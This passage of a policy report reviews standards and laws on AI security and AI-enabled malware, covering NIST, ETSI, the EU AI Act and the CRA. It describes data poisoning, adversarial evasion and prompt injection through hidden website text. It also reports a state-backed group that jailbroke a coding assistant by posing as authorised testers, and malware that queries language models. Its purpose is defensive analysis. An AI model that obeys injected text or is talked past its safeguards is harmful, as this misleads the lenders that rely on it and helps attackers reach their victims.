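None of the overlays seems to have reached a public draft. In August 2025, THE Journal's *Proposed NIST Cybersecurity Guidelines Aim to Safeguard AI Systems* (2025) reported that NIST planned to publish the first draft in fiscal year 2026, which ended in September 2026. The target in the January outline was April to June. In May, Victoria Pillitteri, who manages NIST's security engineering and risk management group, said the predictive overlay would arrive that summer, according to Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026). In early December 2026, NIST's project page still offered only the original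 concept paper and the January outline. NIST plans to finish the series in 2027. Even then, NIST says, organisations will be able to adopt "as many – or as few" of the suggestions as they like.

### "Super intelligence" in US documents

On 20 October 2026, NIST renamed the overlay project from COSAiS (Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems) to COSIS because of the September executive order. NIST did not alter documents it had already issued, so the project page uses the term "predictive SI" while the outline uses "predictive AI". Anyone searching for US guidance now needs to try both the old and new terms, including for the names of organisations. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, for example, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* uses the new name.

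The new term also appears in bank supervision. OCC (2026), a framework from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency for its bank examiners, defines SI as the technologies formerly known as AI, along with their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". A simple scoring model that counted as AI before the order therefore now counts as SI.

The framework covers the use of SI in credit decisions, but a footnote refers examiners to an earlier bulletin on model risk for systems that are neither generative nor agents. If the lender were a bank supervised by the OCC, its scoring model would mainly fall under the bulletin, and the language model that reads websites under the new framework. An examiner would need to look at both models, because text that fools the language model can change the score.

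The OCC bases the strength of controls on the consequences of failure, however sophisticated the technology is. A simple program that can start payments may need tighter controls than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. This rule also makes sense for protecting against manipulation, because attackers care about what a decision is worth to them.

### Data security guidance and catalogues of attacks

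In May 2025, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK published joint guidance on AI data security. It covers the data supply chain, maliciously modified data, and data drift, in which real-world data gradually stops resembling the training data. It recommends provenance records, digital signatures, encryption and access controls. These measures would help more against a dishonest employee than against the fraud ring.

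ISO/IEC 27090, an international standard that was still a draft in 2025, covers security threats and failures specific to AI systems. It is designed as guidance, so it will not contain requirements that auditors can certify against.

OWASP and MITRE publish catalogues that help organisations decide what to test. OWASP, a nonprofit community for software security, maintains the AI Exchange, a collection of threats and controls, and a list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models. Prompt injection is first in the list's 2025 edition, and data and model poisoning is fourth. MITRE, a US nonprofit research organisation, runs ATLAS, which catalogues attack techniques, countermeasures and case studies. Vassilev and colleagues draw on ATLAS for the VirusTotal incident and for a case in which researchers trained a copy of the email security company Proofpoint's model and used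 what they learned to get past the real one. The Proofpoint case is useful to testers because it shows an attack on a whole product.

ETSI cites the AI Exchange for ten of its 13 principles, ATLAS for five, and the previous edition of NIST's taxonomy for only one. A team that follows these references will find more detail than the standard contains, but it does not have to follow them to comply.

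Official advice on what to do after an attack is less developed. ETSI requires organisations to write and test an incident plan and a recovery plan. MeriTalk reports that NIST intends to adapt its general incident response guidance to AI, after a workshop with more than 400 participants. The workshop report warns that response plans built for conventional software may be incomplete for AI systems. For example, a company can often recover from an ordinary break-in by restoring a recent backup, but a backup of a poisoned model has the same fault, and retraining on the same records would reintroduce the fault.

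### What is recommended and how well it works

The table compares the main recommendations with the evidence from earlier sections. "Listed" means a document describes the measure as an option but does not require it.

| Threat | Measure | Source | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Record where data came from and verify that nobody has changed it | ETSI requires records for public data; the joint data security guidance recommends both | Strong against later tampering; no protection if the original data is poisoned |
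| Poisoning | Check and clean training data | ETSI requires it; Vassilev and colleagues list methods | Mixed: simple checks find exact copies, but realistic backdoor records got past popular outlier detectors |
| Poisoning | Scan the finished model for backdoors | Vassilev and colleagues list it | Weak for tables of records: four defences missed most or all backdoors in one set of tests |
| Poisoning | Train models on separate slices and let them vote | Vassilev and colleagues list it | Proven, but only up to a limited number of bad records |
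| Evasion | Adversarial training | Vassilev and colleagues list it | Moderate: helps against expected attacks and carries over poorly to others |
| Evasion | Randomised smoothing or formal verification | Vassilev and colleagues list both | Proven, but only for small changes |
| Evasion | Security testing before deployment | ETSI requires it; NIST proposes related controls | Depends on the test: fixed attacks flipped none of Jev's correct answers, while an adaptive search flipped 58 of 180 |
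| Evasion | Limit how fast outsiders can query the model | ETSI gives it as an example | Good against attacks that need many queries; none against attacks prepared on another model |
| Influence | Filter outside text or train the model to distrust it | Vassilev and colleagues list both; ETSI requires checks on inputs | Mixed: newer models resist much better, but adaptive attacks still succeed |
| Influence | Limit what the model is allowed to do | ETSI requires it; Vassilev and colleagues list it | Strong against forbidden actions; weak against false information |
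| All three | Log activity and watch for changes | ETSI requires logs and recommends analysing them; NIST proposes real-time monitoring | Finds crude attacks; a single wrong decision or a dormant backdoor looks normal |

The taxonomy lists measures with mathematical guarantees only as options. ETSI mostly requires ordinary security practices, which are cheaper and apply to almost any system but give no assurance about how the model behaves under attack. The main exception is limiting permissions, which works even after an attacker has manipulated the model.

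### Requiring a process or a result

Most of these requirements are for steps an organisation must take: assessing threats, documenting data, running tests and keeping logs. The main argument for requiring steps rather than results is that researchers don't yet know how to guarantee that a system will resist manipulation. If a standard had required one of the ten detectors of adversarial examples that Carlini and Wagner later bypassed, companies would have had to keep using a broken defence until the standard changed. According to Washington Technology, Pillitteri said that standards can't keep pace with AI and described the planned guidance as a basic playbook that companies can build on.

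A compulsory minimum robustness score would also need an agreed test. Vassilev and colleagues say that reliable benchmarks are lacking and that an organisation may have to trade accuracy against robustness and fairness. A lender required to reach a high robustness score might do so with a model that misjudges honest applicants more often. The right balance also differs between a $500 loan and a mortgage.

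The argument against this approach is that an organisation can follow the process and still run a system that is easy to fool. Two lenders could both test their forgery checkers, keep the results and log every upload, and so have records to show an auditor. The first might find that an adaptive attacker succeeds within ten attempts 5% of the time. The second might test only a fixed set of old forgeries, record that its checker caught them all, and never learn that an adaptive attacker would succeed within ten attempts 80% of the time. ETSI also lets organisations weigh the cost of controls against their own risk tolerance, although some of the harm from a bad decision falls on other people.

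The requirement to "withstand" attacks could in principle distinguish between the two lenders, but only if assessors agree on what it means. A standard could go further by requiring an adaptive test and making the organisation tell its customers and auditors the attacker's success rate and the number of attempts. It would not need to choose a defence or set a universal pass mark. Researchers can already measure this success rate, as Gray Swan's results for AI agents show. The figure would not prove that a system is secure against untried attacks, but the second lender could no longer present its test as equal to the first lender's.

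## Legal duties to make AI systems resist manipulation

ETSI's standard and NIST's guidance are voluntary for most companies. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, makes resistance to manipulation a legal duty for some AI systems. The Act entered into force in August 2024, but this duty doesn't bind anyone yet because the EU postponed it in July 2026.

### Which decision systems count as high-risk

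Article 15 applies only to high-risk systems. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, such as judging people's creditworthiness, screening job applicants and deciding on public benefits. AI can also be high-risk as a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device, if the law requires an outside body to assess that product.

| Decision system | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
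| Scoring loan applicants | Yes | Annex III lists creditworthiness |
| Screening CVs | Yes | Annex III lists recruitment |
| Blocking suspicious payments | Usually not | Annex III exempts the detection of financial fraud |
| Moderating posts | Usually not | Annex III does not list it |
| Detecting malicious files | Usually not | Annex III does not list it |

The credit entry concerns individuals, so a model that scores only companies falls outside it.

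The lender's forgery checker is a borderline case. Its purpose is to detect fraud, which suggests it is exempt, but its answer also helps decide who gets a loan. JRC's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act*, a report on the original proposal by the European Commission's research centre, explains that the cybersecurity requirement applies to an AI system as a whole. The lender should therefore assume that Article 15 covers the checker if it is part of a system that approves loans. The Commission's published draft guidelines on classification also deal with complex and interconnected systems, according to Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* (2026).

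### What Article 15 requires

Paragraph 5 of the official text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page requires high-risk AI systems to be resilient against attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, providers must have measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" data poisoning, model poisoning (tampering with pre-trained components), adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and model flaws.

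The lender could prevent poisoning by the fraud ring by counting new loans per employer before it retrains the model. It could detect poisoning by watching for a sudden rise in scores among one employer's staff, and respond by sending those applications to a loan officer. It could resolve the problem by deleting the ring's records and retraining. A limit on the size of loans the system approves without human review would count as control, because it caps the loss from an unnoticed attack.

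The words "where appropriate" are vague, but they qualify only the measures, not the duty to be resilient. A provider can probably leave out a measure that doesn't fit its system. For example, a lender that trains every model from scratch has no pre-trained components to protect. But a lender that accepts scans from the public would find it much harder to justify doing nothing about altered scans.

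Article 15 is less clear about how resilient a system must be. Paragraph 1 requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but the article gives no numbers. These aims can also conflict. For example, adversarial training can make a model less accurate on unaltered inputs, so a lender could cite Article 15 to justify either using it or not using it.

The provider makes this judgement first. Among the Annex III uses, only biometric systems currently involve an outside assessment body, so a lender assesses its own credit model, and an authority may question the result later. Article 13 requires the provider to state in the instructions for use the level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity it has tested, but does not require the tests to be adaptive.

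### Whether influence falls under the wording

An instruction hidden on an applicant's website probably falls under paragraph 5 of Article 15, although the article does not mention prompt injection. The instruction is an input designed to cause the model to make a mistake, and it exploits a known weakness of language models.

The cybersecurity duty probably does not cover ordinary lies. If a website falsely claims ten years in business and the language model correctly reports "ten", the model has made no mistake. A broader reading would place the vulnerability in the wider system, which accepts the claim without checking it, and would legally require the lender to verify important facts elsewhere. But that reading would turn almost any successful loan fraud into a cybersecurity failure. Honest gaming, such as paying off a debt before applying, is not an attack under either reading.

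The word "unauthorised" raises a separate problem, because the members of the fraud ring were real customers entitled to borrow and repay. However, nobody had authorised them to change how the model makes decisions, which is what paragraph 5 is about. *prEN 18282*, a draft standard from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, supports this broader reading of "unauthorised". It takes its definition of AI cybersecurity from a recital (an explanatory paragraph in the Act's preamble) that refers to "malicious third parties".

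The draft also defines indirect prompt injection and counts false material planted in a retrieval source as data poisoning, so companies that follow it would have to consider some forms of influence. But the courts, not the draft, ultimately decide what the Act means.

### When the duties apply

Article 15 was due to apply to credit scoring, hiring and the other Annex III uses from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed this to 2 December 2027 and set a date of 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It did so because, according to its recitals, technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the necessary authorities.

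Even then, systems already in use will be exempt until their design changes significantly. A vendor can also keep selling new copies of a system if the first copy was on the market in time. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

A lender that launches a scoring model in November 2027 could therefore run it for years without having to meet Article 15. Suppose the lender retrains the model every year on new loans but keeps the same inputs and algorithm. The regulation doesn't specify whether retraining counts as a significant design change. If retraining doesn't count, poisoned records could enter the model every year without the Article 15 duty to guard against them ever taking effect.

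### What a harmonised standard does

The European Commission asks European standards bodies to write harmonised standards, which turn legal requirements into technical ones. Companies don't have to follow these standards, but if a company does, authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they have evidence that it doesn't. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, this presumption begins only after the Commission has reviewed the standard and published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. ETSI's EN 304 223 is a European Standard, but that status alone does not create the presumption.

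EN 18286, on quality management, was the first standard for the AI Act to complete this process. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it in July 2026, and Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its legal effect to 14 October 2026. EVS's *EN 18286* explains that the standard supports Article 17. Following it therefore creates no presumption that a system meets the Act's requirements on resistance to attacks.

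That is the purpose of prEN 18282, a draft standard that went out for public comment in May 2026. Germany's standards body, DIN (2026), accepted comments until 15 July. Publication is planned for 12 January 2027. If the Commission then takes about three months, as it did with EN 18286, companies could rely on the standard from about April 2027, seven to eight months before Article 15 applies to credit scoring.

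The rush to finish the standards may lower their quality. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a temporary procedure that skips the final vote on a draft if the first round of consultation is positive. Comments from that round are then left for the next edition. If prEN 18282 follows this procedure, companies could spend the first years under Article 15 using a standard with faults that reviewers have already identified.

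The draft is much more detailed than Article 15. It covers all five types of measure for each attack the Act names, and it has clauses on poisoning tests, adversarial tests, assumptions about the attacker's knowledge, and acceptance criteria. It is also meant to provide "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure is adequate. But where a technique is not reasonably attainable, a provider can use another and justify the choice in its documentation.

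CEN-CENELEC define an adversarial example as an input with a "small perturbation", which would exclude many of the cropped and masked images that real attackers have used. Their definition of model evasion has no such limit, so testers should use that one.

### Products that also fall under the Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), sets security requirements for "products with digital elements", which include most software sold in the EU. Its main requirements apply from 11 December 2027. A malware detector is usually not a high-risk AI system, but its maker will still have security duties under the CRA.

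Some products fall under both the AI Act and the CRA, such as a CV screener that a company sells as software. Under Article 12 of the CRA, reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, a product that meets the CRA's essential requirements can count as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act. The manufacturer's declaration of conformity must show that the product has reached the required level of cybersecurity. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) notes that the AI Act still governs accuracy and robustness.

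Engineers could easily misread Article 15's division between robustness and cybersecurity. According to *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), machine-learning researchers use "robustness" for resistance to unwanted changes in a model's output, whether or not an attacker causes them. Article 15 covers errors and faults under robustness (paragraph 4) and attacks under cybersecurity (paragraph 5). Resistance to adversarial examples is therefore legally a cybersecurity requirement, which CRA compliance can satisfy.

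Because the CRA's requirements cover all kinds of software, a manufacturer might meet them by controlling access and issuing updates promptly, without ever testing its CV screener on altered CVs. Under the European Commission's *Recital 77*, however, the CRA risk assessment should consider attempts to alter an AI system's behaviour, such as data poisoning. A recital guides how courts read a law but does not create a duty by itself.

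The lender can't use this route for its own scoring model, because the CRA covers products on the market and the lender doesn't sell the model.

### What manufacturers must report now

One part of the CRA already applies. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting and severe incidents that affect a product's security. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page gives these deadlines:

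| Report | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after the manufacturer learns of the problem |
| Full notification | 72 hours after it learns of the problem |
| Final report on a vulnerability | 14 days after a fix or other corrective measure is available |
| Final report on a severe incident | Within a month |

Manufacturers file these reports through the platform described in ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)*. The reporting duty also covers products that were on the market before the CRA's main rules apply and, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*, products the manufacturer no longer supports.

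It is unclear when manipulation of an AI model must be reported. The law firm Freshfields says a vulnerability is actively exploited when reliable evidence shows that a malicious actor has used it without the system owner's permission. If criminals used one block of harmless text to get many malicious files past a detector, as researchers did with Cylance's product in 2019, the detector's maker would probably have to report it. A single forged pay slip that passes a commercial checker is weaker evidence of a vulnerability, because every classifier makes some mistakes. Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, suggests considering a voluntary report when it is unclear how to classify a case.

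### Sector rules in the United States

US federal law has no general counterpart to Article 15, so duties depend on the sector. Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act requires makers of internet-connected medical devices to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a plan for handling vulnerabilities, maintain processes that provide reasonable assurance of security, and list the device's software components. The section does not name poisoning or evasion, but the FDA named both in nonbinding draft guidance in January 2025. Manufacturers still have a reason to follow such guidance because the FDA decides whether they can sell the device.

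In finance, New York State's cybersecurity regulation requires the companies it covers to assess risks, control access and report certain incidents within 72 hours. It protects computer systems and confidential information, but it doesn't name poisoning, evasion or prompt injection. The fraud ring didn't break into any system or steal any data, so a lender could follow these rules and still train a model on the ring's loans. The state regulator's 2024 letter on AI risks added no new requirements. Lenders and device makers under these rules have only guidance on these specific attacks.

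### Who is responsible in the lender's case

Suppose the lender operates in the EU and Article 15 applies to its model. The lender built the model and uses it under its own name, so it is the provider and has to meet Article 15's requirements itself. It is also the deployer, the Act's term for an organisation that uses an AI system.

If the ring's loans lead to wrong approvals, the ring has committed fraud, but the lender has not necessarily broken the Act. An authority would look at what measures the lender took and why it considered them adequate. A lender that checked new loans by employer and kept an earlier model to fall back on would have a reasonable defence even if the ring succeeded.

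If the lender had done nothing, the authority could fine it up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two, and in 2026 the European Union extended this rule to companies slightly above that size. Such a company with a turnover of €100 million could therefore be fined at most €3 million.

If the lender buys the scoring system, the vendor is the provider and must meet Article 15, while the lender must follow the instructions, monitor the system and tell the vendor about risks it finds. But the lender becomes the provider if it substantially modifies the system, and the original vendor must then supply documentation, explain known failure modes and give technical access for testing. Retraining the system on the lender's own loan records might count as a substantial modification, so the contract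 should specify who checks those records for poisoning.

Suppose instead that hidden text on a bakery's website causes the language model to describe a failing business as thriving, and the scoring model approves the owner's loan. The lender connected the two models, so it is responsible for the combined system. The amended Act will require the lender and the language model's supplier to agree in writing on the information, access and help the lender needs to comply. Authorities will be able to fine either of them for failing to do so. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt unless they supply a general-purpose AI model. The provision doesn't mention datasets, so a lender that buys loan records should write its own terms on where they came from.

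The AI Act provides for fines, not compensation, so it doesn't determine who bears the loss from the bad loans. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products, including software, that reach the market after 9 December 2026, but only individuals can claim under it, and not for financial loss alone. The lender therefore bears the loss unless it can recover the money by suing the fraudsters, if it can find them, or a vendor that broke its contract.

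## Whether the standards and laws cover AI-enabled malware

The example lender could meet every duty in Article 15 and still lose its payroll records to malware that a model helped write, because the attack doesn't have to touch the scoring model. A standard or law could help by naming this kind of malware so that defenders plan for it, by calling for measures they weren't already taking, or by placing duties on the companies that could stop attackers from using models for malware.

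### The NIST draft that names the threat

The draft Cyber AI Profile by Megas and colleagues names AI-generated malware. It builds on NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary list of 106 outcomes that a security programme should achieve, such as keeping an inventory of software or testing backups. For every outcome, the draft has a separate entry for each of its three areas (Secure, Defend and Thwart), and each entry has a proposed priority of high, moderate or foundational.

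The outcome on training specialist staff shows how the entries differ. Under Secure, the people who protect AI systems should learn about AI-specific threats. Under Defend, AI can generate realistic practice attacks. Under Thwart, incident responders need training to recognise attacks that used AI.

The introduction to Thwart gives three examples of AI-enabled attack: personalised phishing (including deepfakes), AI-generated malware, and agents that carry out several phases of an intrusion. In the malware example, attackers use AI to disguise what their code does or to evade signature-based detection. The example mentions instructions hidden in harmless-looking files and malware that runs only in a computer's memory. Both techniques predate chatbots, so the example gives defenders little idea of what AI changes. The introduction doesn't describe malware that queries a model while it runs,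 which falls somewhere between the second and third examples.

The draft is still far from final, and the next version will be the first full public draft. NIST held three online working sessions on it in April and May 2026 and was still reviewing comments in November. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) summarises a January meeting that will inform the next version. Its abstract lists AI-enabled defence among the main themes but not AI-enabled attack, so there is little reason to expect the next version to add much on malware.

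### What the Thwart entries ask for

Many entries contain the phrase "standard cybersecurity practices apply", which means NIST found nothing specific to AI and considers an ordinary security programme sufficient. Of the 106 Thwart entries, 39 consist only of this phrase (one has "patches" instead of "practices"). Another 34 contain the phrase with a reason or a reference to Defend, and 33 have content of their own. A reader could classify a few entries differently.

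| Part of the framework | Standard practices only | With a reason or pointer | Own content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | 20 | 2 | 9 |
| Identify | 5 | 13 | 3 |
| Protect | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| Detect | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Respond | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| Recover | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 39 | 34 | 33 |

Half of the 39 are in Govern, which deals with policies, roles and suppliers. Nearly half of the entries in Protect and Detect, which matter more for stopping malware, have their own content.

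Most of that content is familiar, though. The high-priority entry on unauthorised software (PR.PS-05) calls for strict rules on what staff download and install on production systems, because unscanned code can bring in AI-enabled malware. A company that already controls installations would have nothing to change.

The entry on monitoring software as it runs (DE.CM-09) has moderate priority. It warns that AI-enabled attacks may use the victim's own computing resources, and says defenders should watch for anything unusual. But *AI Malware*, an assessment by the threat intelligence company Recorded Future, found no confirmed case of malware running its own model on a victim's machine. The malware that defenders have seen, such as LAMEHUG, sends its requests to a model elsewhere. QUIETVAULT, which uses AI tools already on the victim's computer, is closer to what the entry describes.

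The draft does include advice that would help against LAMEHUG, but puts it under Secure. The entry on mapping network traffic (ID.AM-03) recommends separating AI tools' traffic from that of people and other software. A company that did this could notice an unknown program contacting a model provider. The matching Thwart entry says only that knowing normal traffic patterns makes abnormal traffic easier to spot. A company that uses no AI might skip Secure and miss the more useful advice.

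The clearest new request, in the entry on finding the cause of an incident (RS.AN-03), is for investigators to search explicitly for signs that the attacker used AI. This would produce better figures on how common these attacks are, even if it rarely helps stop the one under investigation. Another entry suggests blocking or isolating systems automatically, which matters more against a fast attack.

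### Documents written to protect AI

The stated aim of ETSI's standard, EN 304 223, is "to help protect AI systems". It defines adversarial attacks, data poisoning and model inversion, but it neither defines malware made with AI nor includes a principle on it. CLOSEDQUORUM, malware that chooses its next action by a vote among four commercial models, fits ETSI's definition of an AI system because it generates decisions for objectives that people set. If its developer followed the standard, the malware would only become harder for others to manipulate.

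NIST's taxonomy of attacks, AI 100-2, comes slightly closer to covering AI-enabled malware. For generative AI, it includes "misuse enablement", in which an attacker gets round the restrictions on what a model will produce, for example by tricking a chatbot into writing ransomware. But the taxonomy treats this as an attack on the chatbot and gives no advice to the ransomware's victims.

The draft of ISO/IEC 27090 covers threats to AI systems, and Article 15 of the AI Act covers the resilience of high-risk AI systems. Neither covers attackers who use AI against ordinary computers. The October 2026 US practices on AI incidents cover agents that exceed their limits without instruction, not attacks by outsiders.

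These omissions are all a matter of scope and don't leave a gap, because general security rules also cover malware written by a model. NIST's catalogue of controls, SP 800-53, includes one on malicious code (SI-3), which applies regardless of who or what wrote the code. The EU's NIS2 Directive requires organisations in sectors such as energy, transport and health to manage cybersecurity risks, whether or not attackers use AI.

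New York's financial regulator gives companies clearer notice of AI-enabled malware than ETSI's standard does. In a 2024 letter on AI risks, it warned that AI can speed up the development of new malware variants and help ransomware get past security controls. It told companies, including banks, to take these threats into account under a regulation they already have to follow.

Standards that protect AI can also help indirectly against AI-enabled malware. A malware detector that resists evasion will catch more malware, and a coding assistant with narrow permissions is less useful to malware like QUIETVAULT.

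### Attackers' use of AI in MITRE's catalogues

ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of techniques used in real attacks, has an entry for attackers who obtain AI tools to help with tasks such as researching targets, writing scripts and developing malware. MITRE classes this as preparation before attackers reach a victim, and notes that victims can't easily prevent it because it happens outside their systems.

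ATLAS mainly covers attacks on AI systems, but it also lists some uses of AI by attackers. These include generating malicious commands with a language model, as LAMEHUG does, and using an AI service's programming interface to pass commands to malware.

Both catalogues are voluntary, and the older ATT&CK entries are more practical for a defender. CLOSEDQUORUM reads passwords from Windows' memory, injects code into another program and creates scheduled tasks, and ATT&CK has an entry with detection advice for each. A security team that already tests itself against ATT&CK has therefore practised defending against much of the attack.

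### What the law asks of companies that supply models

A provider can disable malware that depends on its model, which no victim can do, and some laws now apply to the largest providers.

The AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk. It presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026.

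A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 gives providers a way to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter names four risks that signatories must always consider, including cyber offence. This covers models that make large-scale, sophisticated attacks possible, for instance by lowering the barrier for attackers or by automating how flaws are found and exploits are written. Signatories must decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, evaluate their models against that limit, and add safeguards where needed. Meta declined to sign, but companies that don't sign must still meet the Act's duties in some other way.

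The code suits tools such as exploit_agent, which needs a model that can analyse an update and write a working exploit. It suits CLOSEDQUORUM much less well, because that malware prompts each model to pick an action from a short menu, which takes no hacking skill. The commands that LAMEHUG requests are ones system administrators use every day. An evaluation of hacking ability would not flag a model for either ability, so a provider would have to notice the misuse from what its customers were asking.

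According to SC Media, CLOSEDQUORUM's prompts describe each model as an "advanced malware strategist". A provider should be able to find such wording easily by searching its records, but the developer could change it just as easily.

California's law on frontier models, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it and report serious incidents. A cyberattack counts as a catastrophic risk only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight and a single incident could either kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Ransomware that costs a hospital $20 million falls far below the damage threshold. An attack that a person directs step by step doesn't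 count either, whatever its size, unless it fits another of the law's categories. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, takes a similar approach.

### Account bans

The main obstacle for attackers who use commercial models is the provider's own enforcement. The big providers' terms of use forbid creating malware, and a provider can close an account without waiting for a court.

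Account bans usually come after some of the harm is done. In September 2025 Anthropic found a Chinese state-backed group using the company's coding assistant to target about 30 organisations. The group had got the model to help by posing as a security company doing authorised tests. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the campaign, banned accounts as it identified them and notified affected organisations, but the attackers had already broken into a few of their targets.

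Refusals by the model come earlier but are unreliable. IBM studied Slopoly, a model-written script that a criminal group used during a ransomware attack in early 2026 to keep access to a server for more than a week. Its variable names reflect its malicious purpose, so either the model had no safeguards against writing such code or the attackers got past them.

Stolen keys make enforcement harder because the account belongs to an innocent customer. If the provider shuts it down, that customer loses service and the attacker switches to another key. CLOSEDQUORUM also spreads its requests across four companies, and each sees only its own part of the exchange. All four would have to act to disable a copy completely, and none of the laws above specifically requires them to tell each other about such an account.

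### Models that anyone can download

Account bans don't affect an attacker who runs a downloaded model. The attacker has the weights and can remove the model's tendency to refuse by training it further, and nobody else sees the requests.

The EU's rules can apply before a model's release. The AI Act exempts open-source models from some paperwork, but not if they pose systemic risk, so the developer of a very large open-weight model has to assess cyber offence like any other provider of such a model. This requirement usually doesn't cover smaller models. For example, the model that LAMEHUG queries has 32 billion parameters. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so a model of this size would need about 52 trillion tokens to reach the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, well above the totals that Alibaba has published for that generation of its models. The Commission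 can designate a smaller model as a systemic risk, but it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

Hosting companies can also intervene. LAMEHUG reached its open-weight model through Hugging Face, which could cut off the account as a commercial provider would. An attacker who runs the model on a rented or hacked server avoids this too. Against such attackers, the remaining options are to persuade developers to test models carefully before release, to take down the servers, and to arrest the people involved.

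### Criminal law

Criminal law generally treats AI-written malware like any other malware. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which many countries have joined, requires its members to criminalise making or distributing programs designed mainly for computer crime, if the person intends them to be used for that purpose. It exempts authorised security testing. In the United Kingdom, making a hacking tool with this intent is an offence even if nobody uses it. US federal law focuses on use, such as knowingly sending a program that damages someone else's computer.

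A Japanese case shows that using a chatbot is no defence. In October 2024 the Tokyo District Court convicted a man of creating a computer virus with the help of generative AI and gave him a suspended sentence of three years. But the requirement of intent means that a company will rarely have committed a crime if it did not know its model had written some of the code. The requirement also protects most developers of testing tools such as ARTEX, even though criminals use them.

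### Matching CLOSEDQUORUM to existing controls

If AI-enabled malware only does familiar things, defenders may not need documents that specifically address it. Recorded Future takes roughly this view. It describes AI as increasing attackers' existing capabilities, and recommends strengthening existing controls and monitoring the abuse of legitimate AI services.

CLOSEDQUORUM is a good test of the standards and laws because its design relies unusually heavily on AI. Ankura (2026), a consulting firm's summary, lists the malware's actions in enough detail to match each one to a safeguard.

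| What the malware does | Existing control | Main weakness of the control |
|---|---|---|
| Starts running | Allow only approved programs | Hard to maintain on programmers' computers |
| Sends the computer's name, Windows version and administrator status to four models | Restrict which programs can contact outside services | The addresses belong to legitimate companies |
| Reads login details from Windows' memory | Withhold administrator rights and protect that memory | Some staff need administrator rights |
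| Copies browser passwords and cryptocurrency wallets | Alert when an unfamiliar program opens these files | The alert may arrive after the theft |
| Injects code into another program | Behaviour-based detection | Some harmless software behaves similarly |
| Adds startup entries, scheduled tasks and event triggers that pose as Windows Update | Compare these settings with an approved list | Ordinary installations change them too |
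| Sends stolen data to Discord | Block Discord where staff don't need it | The developer could switch to another service |

The menu also has an option to move to other computers, but the version researchers analysed has no code for it. If the developer added that code, dividing the network into separate sections would limit how far the malware could spread.

Every action in the table has a matching control, and only one row involves AI. A safeguard that stops programs from reading Windows' memory works the same way whether a person, a script or a panel of models chose to steal passwords. The first control would be enough by itself if it worked, because malware that can't start can't query the models. Megas and colleagues include this control among the SP 800-53 controls they list for their entry on unauthorised software.

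The table's comparison is theoretical, because nobody has reported testing the controls against a working copy of the malware. Many organisations also lack some of these controls or have configured them badly. The claim that existing controls suffice is therefore about which kinds of safeguard defenders need, and is little guide to how well a typical company would cope.

### Speed and volume

One objection is that a control designed for human attackers may act too late against malware. Suppose the lender's security team looks at urgent alerts within 30 minutes. An attacker working by hand at 40 minutes per step will still be on the first step. Malware that takes two minutes per step could steal passwords, inject code and set up persistence in six minutes. The control works as designed in both cases, but the team may not see the alert about the malware until all three steps are complete.

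Megas and colleagues treat attackers' speed mainly as a reason to raise priorities. For example, they give high priority under Thwart to handling reports of new vulnerabilities, because attackers can exploit flaws quickly and at scale, but say that standard practices apply. Their suggestion to isolate computers automatically addresses speed more directly, but false alarms will cut off some computers unnecessarily. If the lender has 2,000 computers and a false alarm affects one in 1,000 each day, two employees a day will lose access to their work. Most companies would accept this more readily for a payroll computer than for a server that handles every payment.

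The number of attacks is a separate problem. A control that stops 99% of attacks lets one through if a company faces 100 a year and ten if it faces 1,000, so the company suffers ten times the damage even though the control works as well as before. Check Point Research reports that AI reduces the cost and time of attacks. Between February 2025 and February 2026, more than 22,000 different files in malware collections matched Arctic Wolf's rules for signs of AI. This count shows how easily people can now produce such files, but it doesn't measure how much more often companies face them, because a file in a collection isn't an attack on a company.

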